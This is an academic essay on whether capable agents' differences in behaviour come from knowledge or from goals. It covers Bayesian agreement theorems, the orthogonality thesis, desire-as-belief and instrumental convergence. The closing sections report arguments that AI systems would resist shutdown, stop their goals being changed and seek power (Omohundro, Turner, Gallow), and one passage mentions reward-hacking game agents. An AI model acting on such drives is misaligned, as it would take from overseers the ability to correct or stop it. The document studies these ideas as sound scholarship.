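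In the short run, shared evidence can push two people's beliefs further apart even when both reason correctly. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts and an election with two candidates from each party. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert lowers the party's chance to 1/3 because they think it picked its weaker candidate, while the second raises it to 2/3 because they think the same candidate is the strongest in the race.

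Nielsen and Stewart also show that endless evidence need not bring agreement if the condition about zero probabilities fails even slightly. Suppose one person spreads her probability smoothly over all possible biases of a coin. Another spreads 90 per cent of his the same way but puts the other 10 per cent on the coin being exactly fair. By their theorem, he must assign probability 0.9 to eventually agreeing with her completely and 0.1 to ending up disagreeing with her as much as possible. If the coin is fair, he will become almost certain that it is exactly fair, while she will always give that zero probability.

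They argue that rationality does not require people to start with the agreement that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes. This is a serious objection to the view that evidence must settle every dispute. It is a weaker objection to the argument about capable agents, which needs only that the remaining disagreements seldom change a decision. Even when the coin is fair, these two people will both put the chance of heads on the next flip at about a half and accept nearly the same bets on it.

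### Agents with different evidence

Capable agents will often have seen different evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Blackwell and Dubins's agents instead have different priors and the same evidence.

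In one of his examples, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each flips it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, someone draws card 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only that the card is 1 or 2, and Bob learns only that it is not 4. Ann's probability that the card is 1 or 4 is 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3. She can work out his number, and he can work out hers, because hers would also be 1/2 if she had learned that the card was 3 or 4. When Bob says "one third" aloud, he reveals that the card is not 4. If it were 3, Ann would now know this and give a probability of zero.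 She says "one half" instead, so Bob learns that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

For the general proof, suppose Ann's and Bob's probabilities for the event are both common knowledge. Then Ann would give the same probability whatever she had privately learned, among the possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. Her probability therefore equals the average over those possibilities, which is the probability the shared prior assigns to the event given only what is common knowledge. The same is true of Bob's probability. Since they share the prior and the common knowledge, their probabilities must be equal.

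The shared prior is the disputed assumption. The economist John Harsanyi defended it, arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, which may count against Harsanyi, but adds that they may instead suspect each other of systematic biases in reasoning. If bias is the cause, agents should disagree less as they become more capable. If people simply start from different priors, talk alone may not bring them to agreement, and they need shared evidence.

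### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

The formula for the coin doesn't refer to what anyone wants. A woman who has bet on heads and a man who has bet on tails will both come to put the chance of heads at about 0.6, but they will still hope for opposite results. The formula can't show that learning leaves goals unchanged, though, because decision theorists built it on the assumption that knowledge and values are separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the two are mixed in evolved creatures, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The claim that goals don't converge therefore needs a separate argument.

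The best-known statement of this case is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant artificial mind could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

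Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A goal also has to be connected to how the agent makes decisions, which may itself take some intelligence. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence level may be logically possible and still very hard to build.

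Hume's theory would support the thesis. If no belief moves an agent without a desire, then no amount of knowledge can give an agent a goal if it lacks the right desires. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that an agent would need years just to check what it wants. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

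Armstrong starts with idealised agents. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner, would pursue whatever reward it received. Because AIXI needs impossible amounts of computing power, Armstrong then imagines that an agent of this kind, with some goal G, sets out to design a practical machine that pursues G. If the agent could succeed, such a machine can exist. Anyone who denies that it can exist has to say that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to build one would be bound to fail.

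He then argues that if engineers can build a machine of about human ability, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have included saints, torturers and conceptual artists. Engineers could widen the range further by turning instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the threat does not make him less able. One program could contain both the worker and the gunman, who would only have to check whether the work was done.

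Superhuman machines are the hardest case, because the process that creates them might allow only certain goals. Armstrong's best argument here uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. If a human-level agent with goal G asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then chooses the one that serves G best, the two together form a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to claim either that nobody can build an oracle or that it would somehow lose its ability to predict when the questions served a different goal.

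This argument is the most relevant to the wider question, since the oracle supplies the knowledge, the agent supplies the goal, and either can change without the other. It assumes that an agent of human ability would think of the right actions to ask about and understand the answers. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but don't prove it.

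### Whether possibility is enough

These arguments concern which agents are possible, and critics object that such a claim is too weak to matter. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that people call the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have goals hostile to people. The strongest is that an agent's intelligence reveals almost nothing about its goals. According to the post, Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the weakest claim in language that leads readers to accept the others. In practice, intelligence and goals might be closely correlated, for instance because nearly all developers want their systems to get on with people, or because copying evolved minds is the only workable way to build advanced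 AI.

Armstrong anticipates the objection that the thesis is trivial. He replies that a surprising number of people believe any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, so it is worth defending the possibility that one might not. Whether learning does lead agents towards one morality is a separate dispute. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* acknowledges that the thesis is about which designs are possible, not which ones engineers will want to build. It argues that the thesis still matters because it implies that an attempt to build a benevolent AI can fail, and that the AI will not then become benevolent on its own.

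Arbital also states a stronger form of the thesis. Suppose aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, without being more complicated or having a blind spot that keeps it from noticing how pointless they are. This claim is clearly not trivial, since it would be false if agents with odd goals had to reason worse to keep them.

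In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung draws some evidence from existing systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward that its designers specify. The same methods work for more or less any reward, including foolish ones. Some programs that learned to play video games, for example, collected points very skilfully by moving in circles forever. This shows that skill can actually be combined with foolish goals, at least in narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether designers could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems with an equally wide range of rewards.

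These replies show that intelligence does not force agents to share a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reads the thesis as denying only that great ability guarantees any particular final goal. But the argument about capable agents also needs their goals to differ in fact, and the critics are right that the thesis does not address this. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from 2026, grants that almost any goal is possible but argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to improve their intelligence and keep their options open, because they would tend to outlast the rest. Agents could also share a goal because they are copies of one program. If a thousand copies have the same final goal, any difference in how two of them act will come from what each has learned or the situation it is in, however capable they are.

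### The two doctors with better tests

When patients' probabilities of illness are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the doctor who weighs a miss and a false alarm equally and the one who considers a miss nine times as bad disagree about 40 per cent of patients. If both see the result of a test that is right for 90 per cent of the ill and 90 per cent of the healthy, they disagree about 15 per cent. If the test is right for 99 per cent of each, they disagree about 0.4 per cent. If it is never wrong, they always make the same decision, even though they weigh the errors as differently as before.

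Certainty has this effect because the doctors rank the outcomes in the same order. Both would rather treat an ill patient and leave a healthy one alone. The relative severity of the two errors matters only when a doctor has to risk one to avoid the other.

A perfect test can't settle a difference in ranking. Suppose the treatment lengthens life but causes constant nausea, and a third doctor thinks a shorter, more comfortable life is better for the patient. She would not treat even those she knows to be ill. The test may even expose a disagreement that nobody had noticed. If every patient in a clinic has a 5 per cent chance of illness, she and the doctor who weighs both errors equally send everyone home. With a perfect test, he will treat about five patients in a hundred, while she still treats none.

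Better knowledge removes disagreements that arise because agents weigh possible errors differently, but not those that arise because they rank known outcomes differently. As knowledge grows, agents may disagree less often, while differences in their goals explain a larger share of the disagreements that remain. Someone who looked only at how often capable agents disagreed could wrongly conclude that their values had become more alike.

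People who agree on a probability are still uncertain about the outcome, so they can choose differently if their values differ. After 1,000 flips, the two people with the coin both put the chance of heads at about 0.6. Suppose each is offered a bet that wins a dollar on heads and loses a dollar on tails. Someone who minds losing a dollar exactly as much as she enjoys winning one expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and accepts. Someone who minds the loss twice as much expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and refuses. They hold the same belief, so the whole difference comes from their values. Similarly, doctors can be certain that a patient is ill and agree that a drug helps 80 per cent of such patients, yet have no way to tell which ones. Where such uncertainty remains, even very well-informed agents will differ over how to weigh errors.

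### Where beliefs stay apart

Aumann's result requires agents to exchange probabilities and trust each other, but agents who want different things may have good reason to keep their evidence private. The seller of a used car knows its faults, but he wants a high price, so a sensible buyer discounts what he says. Values can also affect what evidence an agent collects, as when only one of the two doctors thinks a test is worth ordering. In these cases the agents act on different beliefs, but their beliefs stay different partly because their goals differ.

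Limited computing power leaves agents with different beliefs even when they share all their evidence. Two chess players see the same board, know the same rules and both want to win, yet they choose different moves because neither can calculate every continuation. The theorems don't cover this difficulty, since they describe agents who draw every conclusion from their evidence without effort. Greater ability should narrow such differences on any given problem, but capable agents also take on harder problems, so the differences may not disappear in practice.

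An agent must sometimes decide before there is enough evidence to settle a question. Suppose patients have taken a new drug for five years without harm. Two doctors who have read every trial may still disagree about whether it causes cancer after thirty years, because one started out more suspicious of drugs of that type. More data will probably settle the matter, but the patient needs a decision now. Even if both doctors want the same thing for the patient, one may prescribe the drug and the other refuse.

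## The case that some beliefs move an agent by themselves

Hume's opponents on this point, called anti-Humeans, hold that beliefs about what is good, or about what there is reason to do, can move an agent without a separate desire. For example, two navigators with the same charts may steer for different ports because each believes a different port would be good to reach. If so, what looks like a difference in goals comes from a difference in belief.

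### Prudence, perception and besires

The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the example of prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) to argue that some beliefs move an agent by themselves. A man who has just eaten a large dinner might buy bread because he will be hungry tomorrow, when the shops are shut. On Nagel's account, the belief that he will have a need tomorrow moves him today, even though he isn't hungry now.

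Nagel accepts that the man wants to buy the bread. But some desires, such as hunger, come over a person, while others arise because the person has taken something into account, and the desire to buy bread is of the second kind. For Nagel, saying that the man also wants to provide for tomorrow only restates that the thought of tomorrow's hunger moves him, so this desire results from his being moved rather than causing it. Nagel's view is therefore compatible with Smith's conclusion that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

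A Humean will say that a person who plans ahead has a standing desire for his own future comfort. Nagel objects that present desires are a poor basis for prudence, because people can want things for their future that they know they will have no use for. A man of forty may want to own a boat at seventy while expecting to hate sailing by then. If only his present desires counted, he would have a reason to save for the boat and none to save for what he will need. Nagel thinks that someone who ignores his future needs treats the future as less real than the present.

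This argument is better at showing what a rational person has reason to do than at showing what moves him. Parfit's man, who doesn't care about future pains that will fall on a Tuesday, knows that they will hurt. Nagel can call him irrational, but if such a man is possible, the belief that a future pain will hurt moves only some of the people who hold it, and a Humean will say that those it doesn't move lack a desire.

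John McDowell, in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), argues that the person who stays unmoved sees the situation differently from the person who acts. For example, two guests at a party might notice a woman standing alone. One sees that she is shy and would be glad of company, and he goes over to her. The other could answer any question about her just as well, but he stays by the food. A Humean would say that only the first guest wants to be kind. McDowell would say that the first guest sees the situation differently, and that anyone who saw it the same way would go over too. He adds that for a virtuous person, the attractions of staying put are not reasons to be weighed against going.

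It is hard to say what the guest by the food has missed. If he knows every fact that anyone can name, the only evidence of a gap in his perception is that he didn't move. Hume's calm passions had the same weakness. The kind guest may also notice sooner that the woman is uneasy, which would be independent evidence that the two guests see her differently. But Sinhababu's theory also predicts this, because it holds that desires direct attention.

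A "besire", a word J. E. J. Altham coined in 1986, is a single state that both describes the world and motivates the agent who has it. Holton's example of the judgement that racism is wrong would be one. The usual objection is that someone can make such a judgement without being motivated by it. A man in a deep depression may still judge that it would be good to visit a friend in hospital, yet feel no inclination to go. Defenders can reply that he no longer makes quite the same judgement, or that such judgements move people only when they are rational and well. The second reply is more plausible, and it turns the view into a claim about rational agents that can be tested with decision theory.

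### Lewis's theorem

The philosopher David Lewis carried out that test in *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1988, reprinted 1999). In his example, a department must hire either Neiss, who is your friend and an agreeable colleague, or Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, if he got the job. According to the anti-Humean, your belief has moved you against your desire.

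Lewis put this view into Jeffrey's decision theory, in which belief and desire apply to the same propositions. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and A° the proposition that it would be good if he did. P gives the agent's probability for a proposition, and V says how much she desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's Desire-as-Belief thesis is that, for a rational agent,

V(A) = P(A°).

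In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) is how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. It is an average over the different ways S₁, S₂ and so on in which A could be true:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ).

These weights already suppose that A is true, so learning A doesn't change them. If the agent also values each complete possibility as she did before, V(A) stays the same. Richard Bradley and Christian List call this the invariance requirement. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, derive the conflict as follows:

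1. By the thesis, the agent's desire for A is P(A°) before she learns A and P(A° | A) afterwards.
2. By invariance, her desire for A is the same before and after.
3. Therefore P(A° | A) = P(A°).

The last line means that A and A° are independent, so learning of Meane's appointment gives her no evidence about whether the appointment is good. Since the thesis should hold for a rational agent at all times, A and A° must remain independent whatever she learns.

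They do not. Suppose a member of the department who missed the meeting thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Meane got the job and a 0.5 probability that it is good if he did, and treats the two as independent. She asks a colleague she trusts on both questions whether at least one of these is true, and he says yes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane has the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
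| Meane has the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He does not have it, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He does not have it, and it would not be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

A and A° now each have a probability of 2/3, and the probability that both are true is 1/3. They are no longer independent, because independence would require 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Her desire also no longer matches her belief. P(A°) has risen to 2/3, but V(A) is still 1/2 if she counts good cases as 1 and the rest as 0. This is because exactly half of the cases in which Meane has the job are still good.

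Lewis gave this shorter proof in *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1996, reprinted 1999). He concluded that no rational agent who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule can satisfy the thesis, except in trivial cases.

One response is that the fault lies in how Jeffrey's theory measures desire. *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne 2015) derives a similar contradiction from a much weaker principle, that someone who learns that one thing is better than another should desire it more. For example, a woman might be certain that she will receive a million dollars and that she will have a pleasant lunch. In Jeffrey's theory, V measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and neither of these is news to her, so both have the same value. Learning that the million is better than the lunch doesn't change this. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that she can't rationally prefer the money.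 The contradiction therefore results partly from treating desires as the value of news, and it affects others besides anti-Humeans.

### Ways out and their costs

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, avoids the contradiction by making the belief conditional:

V(A) = P(A° | A).

In the example, both sides are 1/2 before and after the colleague's answer. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) reconstructs Lewis's reply that this is really a different theory. Once we suppose that Meane has the job, "it is good that he has it" amounts to "something good happens". If G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, Price's equation becomes V(A) = P(G | A). Lewis called this Desire by Necessity. He accepted that it was consistent but said that it was "not the right form" of anti-Humeanism. G is the same for everyone, so two rational agents with the same beliefs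 must have the same desires, and Lewis wanted a theory that allows their desires to differ.

On that theory, two rational navigators with the same evidence and the same priors would steer for the same port. The theory would remove the main assumption behind the argument that goals matter more as knowledge grows, at least for fully rational agents. Campbell thinks Price can avoid this result by letting each agent have its own standard of what counts as good. Two agents could then agree about everything and still want different things. But their standards would explain the difference instead of their beliefs, and so would play the role that Hume gave to desire.

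In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) also let the standard vary. Lewis's proof treats A° as the same proposition for every agent, whatever the agent believes. They point out that the proof fails if the meaning of "good" depends on the agent's state of mind, much as the meaning of "my house" depends on who is speaking. On one such theory, "it is good that Meane got the job" means roughly "I approve of his getting it". When the agent's attitudes change, the same words express a different proposition, whose probability may still match her desire.

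Lewis thought this was too easy, because for almost any strength of desire, some proposition has the same probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that established moral theories give independent reasons for choosing a particular proposition. Some consequentialists, for example, hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own probabilities, so what is right for her changes as she learns. When the word "good" is treated in a similar way, people seem unable to disagree. If one colleague calls the appointment good and another denies it, each is reporting an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can take a difference in attitudes as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Another difficulty is that a belief about one's own approval moves only someone who does approve, and approval looks very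 much like a desire.

Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict what the agent can learn. They describe each possible world by its plain facts and by the truths about what is good, and they set the world's probability equal to the product of the probabilities of these two parts. Learning plain facts then never changes the agent's beliefs about what is good, and the thesis survives every such update. The colleague's answer is not a plain fact, because it mixes who got the job with whether that is good. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, similarly questions whether a person could learn each proposition in the mathematics on its own.

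The restriction is a problem because plain facts often seem to bear on what is good. If the department learns that Meane bullies students, its members should become less confident that it would be good to hire him. Bradley and List can avoid this problem by applying the thesis only to complete descriptions of the facts, which already specify whether he is a bully. But people usually want particular outcomes, such as hiring a particular candidate, and the thesis may then fail for those.

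Bradley and List would give up invariance where facts and goodness are correlated, and Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson later argued that it is false in general. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) gives the example of a woman who is almost certain to survive the day. She won't be excited to hear that she will survive, but she would be devastated to hear that she won't. Jeffrey's scale assigns zero to anything already certain, so the desire for A falls to zero once the agent is sure of A. For the thesis to hold on this scale, her belief that A is good must change as she becomes surer that A is true, even if she learns nothing else about its merits. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change and that her ranking of the outcomes can stay the same.

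The same paper has a counterexample to Lewis's equation that does not assume invariance, so dropping invariance doesn't rescue the equation. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are almost certain, say with probability 0.95, that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, so the equation requires a probability of about 1.9 that it would be good to save both, but no probability can exceed 1. This objection is simpler and more damaging than Lewis's, because it shows that your certainty that something is good is the wrong measure of how much to want it.

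Some philosophers would replace Jeffrey's theory with causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about rather than by how welcome the news of it would be. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest this in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, and Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, shows how it can work. To find the value of A, the agent moves the probability of each case in which A is false to the most similar case in which A is true. In the department example, the probability of the table's third row, where Meane lacks the job but it would be good if he had it, moves to the first row. The probability that things are good is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which equals her probability that it would be good if he had the job.

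This seems the better measure for someone deciding whether to appoint Meane, rather than just waiting for news. But Williams objects to this way of moving probabilities on other grounds. He also shows that Lewis's argument works in other versions of causal decision theory, for instance when an agent is certain how outcomes depend on her acts. And changing the decision theory doesn't help with the case of Ann and Bob.

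Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a rule that does handle that case. A rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × g(w),

where w stands for each complete outcome and g(w) for how good it is. Saving both friends can now count for twice as much as saving one. The rule also covers an example from Russell and Hawthorne, a box that probably holds a pair of socks but may hold a deadly python. If the chance of socks is 95 per cent, the socks are worth 1 and the python −1,000, the expected goodness of getting the box is 0.95 − 50 = −49.05. Getting the box is probably good, and yet no sensible person would want it.

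Broome says that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this rule, so it can't decide between them. Humeans can read g(w) as how far an outcome satisfies the agent's desires, and anti-Humeans can read it as how good the outcome really is. The rule also gives many anti-Humeans less than they want. As Williams notes, it connects desire only to beliefs about complete outcomes, but it is natural to think that someone can also be moved by the belief that giving this money to charity is good. The rule isn't entirely safe from proofs like Lewis's either, since *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* shows that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

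### A belief about the good or a desire to do good

Lewis's theorem refutes one exact equation between belief and desire. Nagel and McDowell never claimed that the two match in degree, so the theorem does not refute their view. Even if the equation had held, it would not have proved them right, because it specifies only which desires a rational agent should have. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, Smith already allows that reason may require certain desires of anyone with certain beliefs.

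Lewis explains the vote for Meane by distinguishing warm desires from cold ones. The desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, because you look forward with pleasure to working with him. The desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can still move you. On this account, you have a standing desire to do what is good, and your belief only specifies what that is. An anti-Humean will object that the standing desire explains very little, since your belief about what is good determines what you want in each case.

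Smith, a Humean, raised another objection to the standing desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a good person who becomes convinced that she ought to help her neighbour comes to care about the neighbour. If her only final goal were to do whatever is good, she would care about him only because helping him is good. This seems a poor account of good people, but it may accurately describe an official who applies whatever rules he believes to be right.

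One advantage of the Humean view is that it can explain the depressed man who no longer wants to visit his friend. An agent can lose a standing desire while its beliefs stay the same, and he seems to have lost one. Anti-Humeans who limit their claim to rational agents can exclude him because he is ill, but they then need an account of rationality that does not simply count people as irrational whenever such beliefs fail to move them.

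The dispute matters much less when the question is why agents act differently. If everyone in the department has the same cold desire to hire whoever it would be good to hire, every difference in their votes comes from their beliefs, just as it would if beliefs moved them without any desire. But a belief about what is good ranks outcomes as better or worse, as values do in the doctor's decision. A doctor who believes that a miss really is nine times as bad as a needless treatment will treat the same patients as one who simply minds a miss nine times as much. Their decisions will differ only if they find evidence about how bad a miss really is. The doctor with the belief then has a reason to change her threshold, while her colleague can accept the same evidence and keep his.

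## The case that circumstances explain more than goals do

Two doctors may agree on how bad it is to miss an illness compared with treating someone needlessly, yet one treats most of her patients and the other treats few, because their clinics see different patients. The patients' records would explain more of this difference than the doctors' values would. Some economists and theorists of artificial intelligence apply this reasoning much more widely. To explain or predict what an agent does, they look at what it knows and the options and trade-offs it faces before they look at what it wants.

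### Shared tastes and different prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) take the saying "there is no disputing about tastes" to mean that there is nothing to dispute, because tastes stay the same from year to year and are the same for everybody. On this view, an economist who sees two people behave differently should keep looking for a difference in their incomes or in the prices they face. Stigler and Becker don't claim to prove that tastes are uniform. They recommend the assumption because they expect it to explain more than the usual approach, which stops looking for an explanation as soon as tastes seem to differ.

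Stigler and Becker use the word "price" broadly. In their theory, people want things such as music appreciation or social distinction, which they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. The shadow price of such a thing is what it costs a person to produce one more unit of it, and this can differ between two people who pay the same prices in the shops.

Music is their main example. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker instead write the amount of appreciation as

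M = M(t, S),

where t is the time spent listening and S is the skill that comes from education and earlier listening. Suppose an hour of music gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, and both would give up an hour of other leisure for two units. The experienced listener goes to the concert and the beginner stays at home, although their tastes are identical. A unit costs the beginner an hour and the experienced listener only twenty minutes.

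A beginner may still have a reason to go, because each concert makes later ones more rewarding. This reason is stronger for the young, who have more years to benefit, so the theory, unlike Marshall's remark, predicts that young beginners are more likely to go than older ones.

With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. A man who wants ten units of euphoria whatever they cost will take two doses when each gives five units, but five when each gives only two. His use grows even though his taste for euphoria stays the same. Stigler and Becker infer that taxes on harmfully addictive goods will do little to reduce addicts' use.

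They explain habits by the cost of information. A shopper who searches for the cheapest supplier may keep returning to that supplier until its price has drifted well above the lowest one available. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the supplier's price drifts up by a fraction δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is about

√(2C / (δp)).

With a search cost of $5, a price of $10 and a drift of 1 per cent, a customer should search once every ten purchases. She may look loyal when she is only avoiding the cost of searching.

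Advertising is the case closest to the contrast between knowledge and values. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertisers create desires. Stigler and Becker reply that advertisers change what buyers believe a product will do for them. Suppose a woman thinks a $100 necklace will bring her one unit of social distinction, and an advertisement persuades her that it will bring two. She now believes distinction costs $50 a unit instead of $100. She may buy the necklace even though she cares about distinction no more than before, and even if the advertisement is false.

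Critics object that this method only gives differences in taste another name. Nobody can observe units of music appreciation. If one woman goes to more concerts than another, an economist can say either that she gets three times as much appreciation from an hour of music or that she likes music three times as much, and both descriptions can fit her choices. An economist who sees no difference in skill can always suppose a hidden one. Stigler and Becker admit that they have partly translated unstable tastes into differences in how people produce what they want. They think this is worthwhile because a theory of prices rules out more than a theory in which tastes can change in any way.

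This defence is good when there is separate evidence of the skill or belief. If people go to more concerts after taking music lessons, and the young respond more than the old, the theory has passed a test it could have failed. The defence is weaker when the only evidence of the skill is the behaviour that the skill is supposed to explain. Stigler and Becker also leave open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which looks like a difference in taste. Even if everyone has the same tastes, those tastes still matter, since the advertisement for the necklace would fail if nobody cared about distinction.

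### Different goals and the same first step

Stigler and Becker can ignore differences in taste only if those differences are small. Another argument allows agents to have almost any final goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does, but concludes that they will often do the same things anyway. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. People with very different ambitions do it because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly any ambition.

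The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this idea to advanced AI systems. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he describes a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire energy and computing power, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in almost every powerful system unless its designers counteract them.

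Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. He thinks more intelligent agents will be easier to predict in this way, because they will be better at recognising what helps them. He allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its agreements a new final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

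A simple example shows how much one can predict without knowing an agent's goals. A traveller comes to a fork. The left path leads only to A. The right path leads to a junction, from which she can go on to B, C or D. She knows the map and has no preference between the paths themselves, and all 24 rankings of the four destinations are equally likely. She turns left only if she likes A best, which is true in 6 of the 24 rankings. Someone who knows the map but not her preferences can therefore predict that she will turn right, with a 3/4 chance of being right. But any guess about her final destination has only a 1/4 chance of being right.

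If there were 99 ends beyond the junction, these figures would be 99 per cent and 1 per cent. More options make her first step easier to predict but her destination harder. Someone who knew her favourite end but had no map could predict where she would finish, but not which way she would turn.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each of which has a reward. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, perhaps with some randomness. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper takes any assignment of rewards to states and considers every way of shuffling those rewards. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if it is optimal in at least as many of the shuffles.

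The proof works by swapping rewards. If some assignment makes A the traveller's best end, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes B the best end, and the traveller should turn right. Every assignment that favours the left path has a partner that favours the right one, so the left path is best in at most half of the shuffles. The argument holds only if the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left and the agent has no other way to reach either set.

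Their broader theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Patience matters because an agent that cares only about its next state would compare A with the junction and ignore what lies beyond it. For a patient agent, being switched off is like reaching a single end that it can never leave, and Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it better to stay alive than to run into a ghost, even though most of those rewards are nothing like the game's usual score.

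Power here means the average reward an agent could obtain from a state across many possible goals, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the traveller's power is 1/2 at A, the average of one draw, and 3/4 at the junction, the average of the highest of three draws.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated settings, that the agent can observe only part of the world in most real tasks, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. Turner later extended the theory to learned policies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

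### How far convergence follows

The philosopher Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The traveller's example left out such costs. Suppose that the value of each end to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that the right path costs her c on the same scale. The probability that she turns right is then

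3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The probability that she heads for the junction is about 55 per cent when the cost c is 0.2 and about 45 per cent when c is 0.3. At the higher cost, someone who knew the map and the cost but not her tastes should bet on the left path, even though the junction still leads to three times as many ends.

Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that in any single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. He nevertheless finds three biases. One is toward acts that leave less to chance, because the value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes and so is less often the highest available. Another is toward acts that allow further choices later, for the same reason that the traveller turns right.

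The remaining bias is towards an agent keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. There are three possible outcomes, and two of them require it to keep its desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This part of the case for convergence is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

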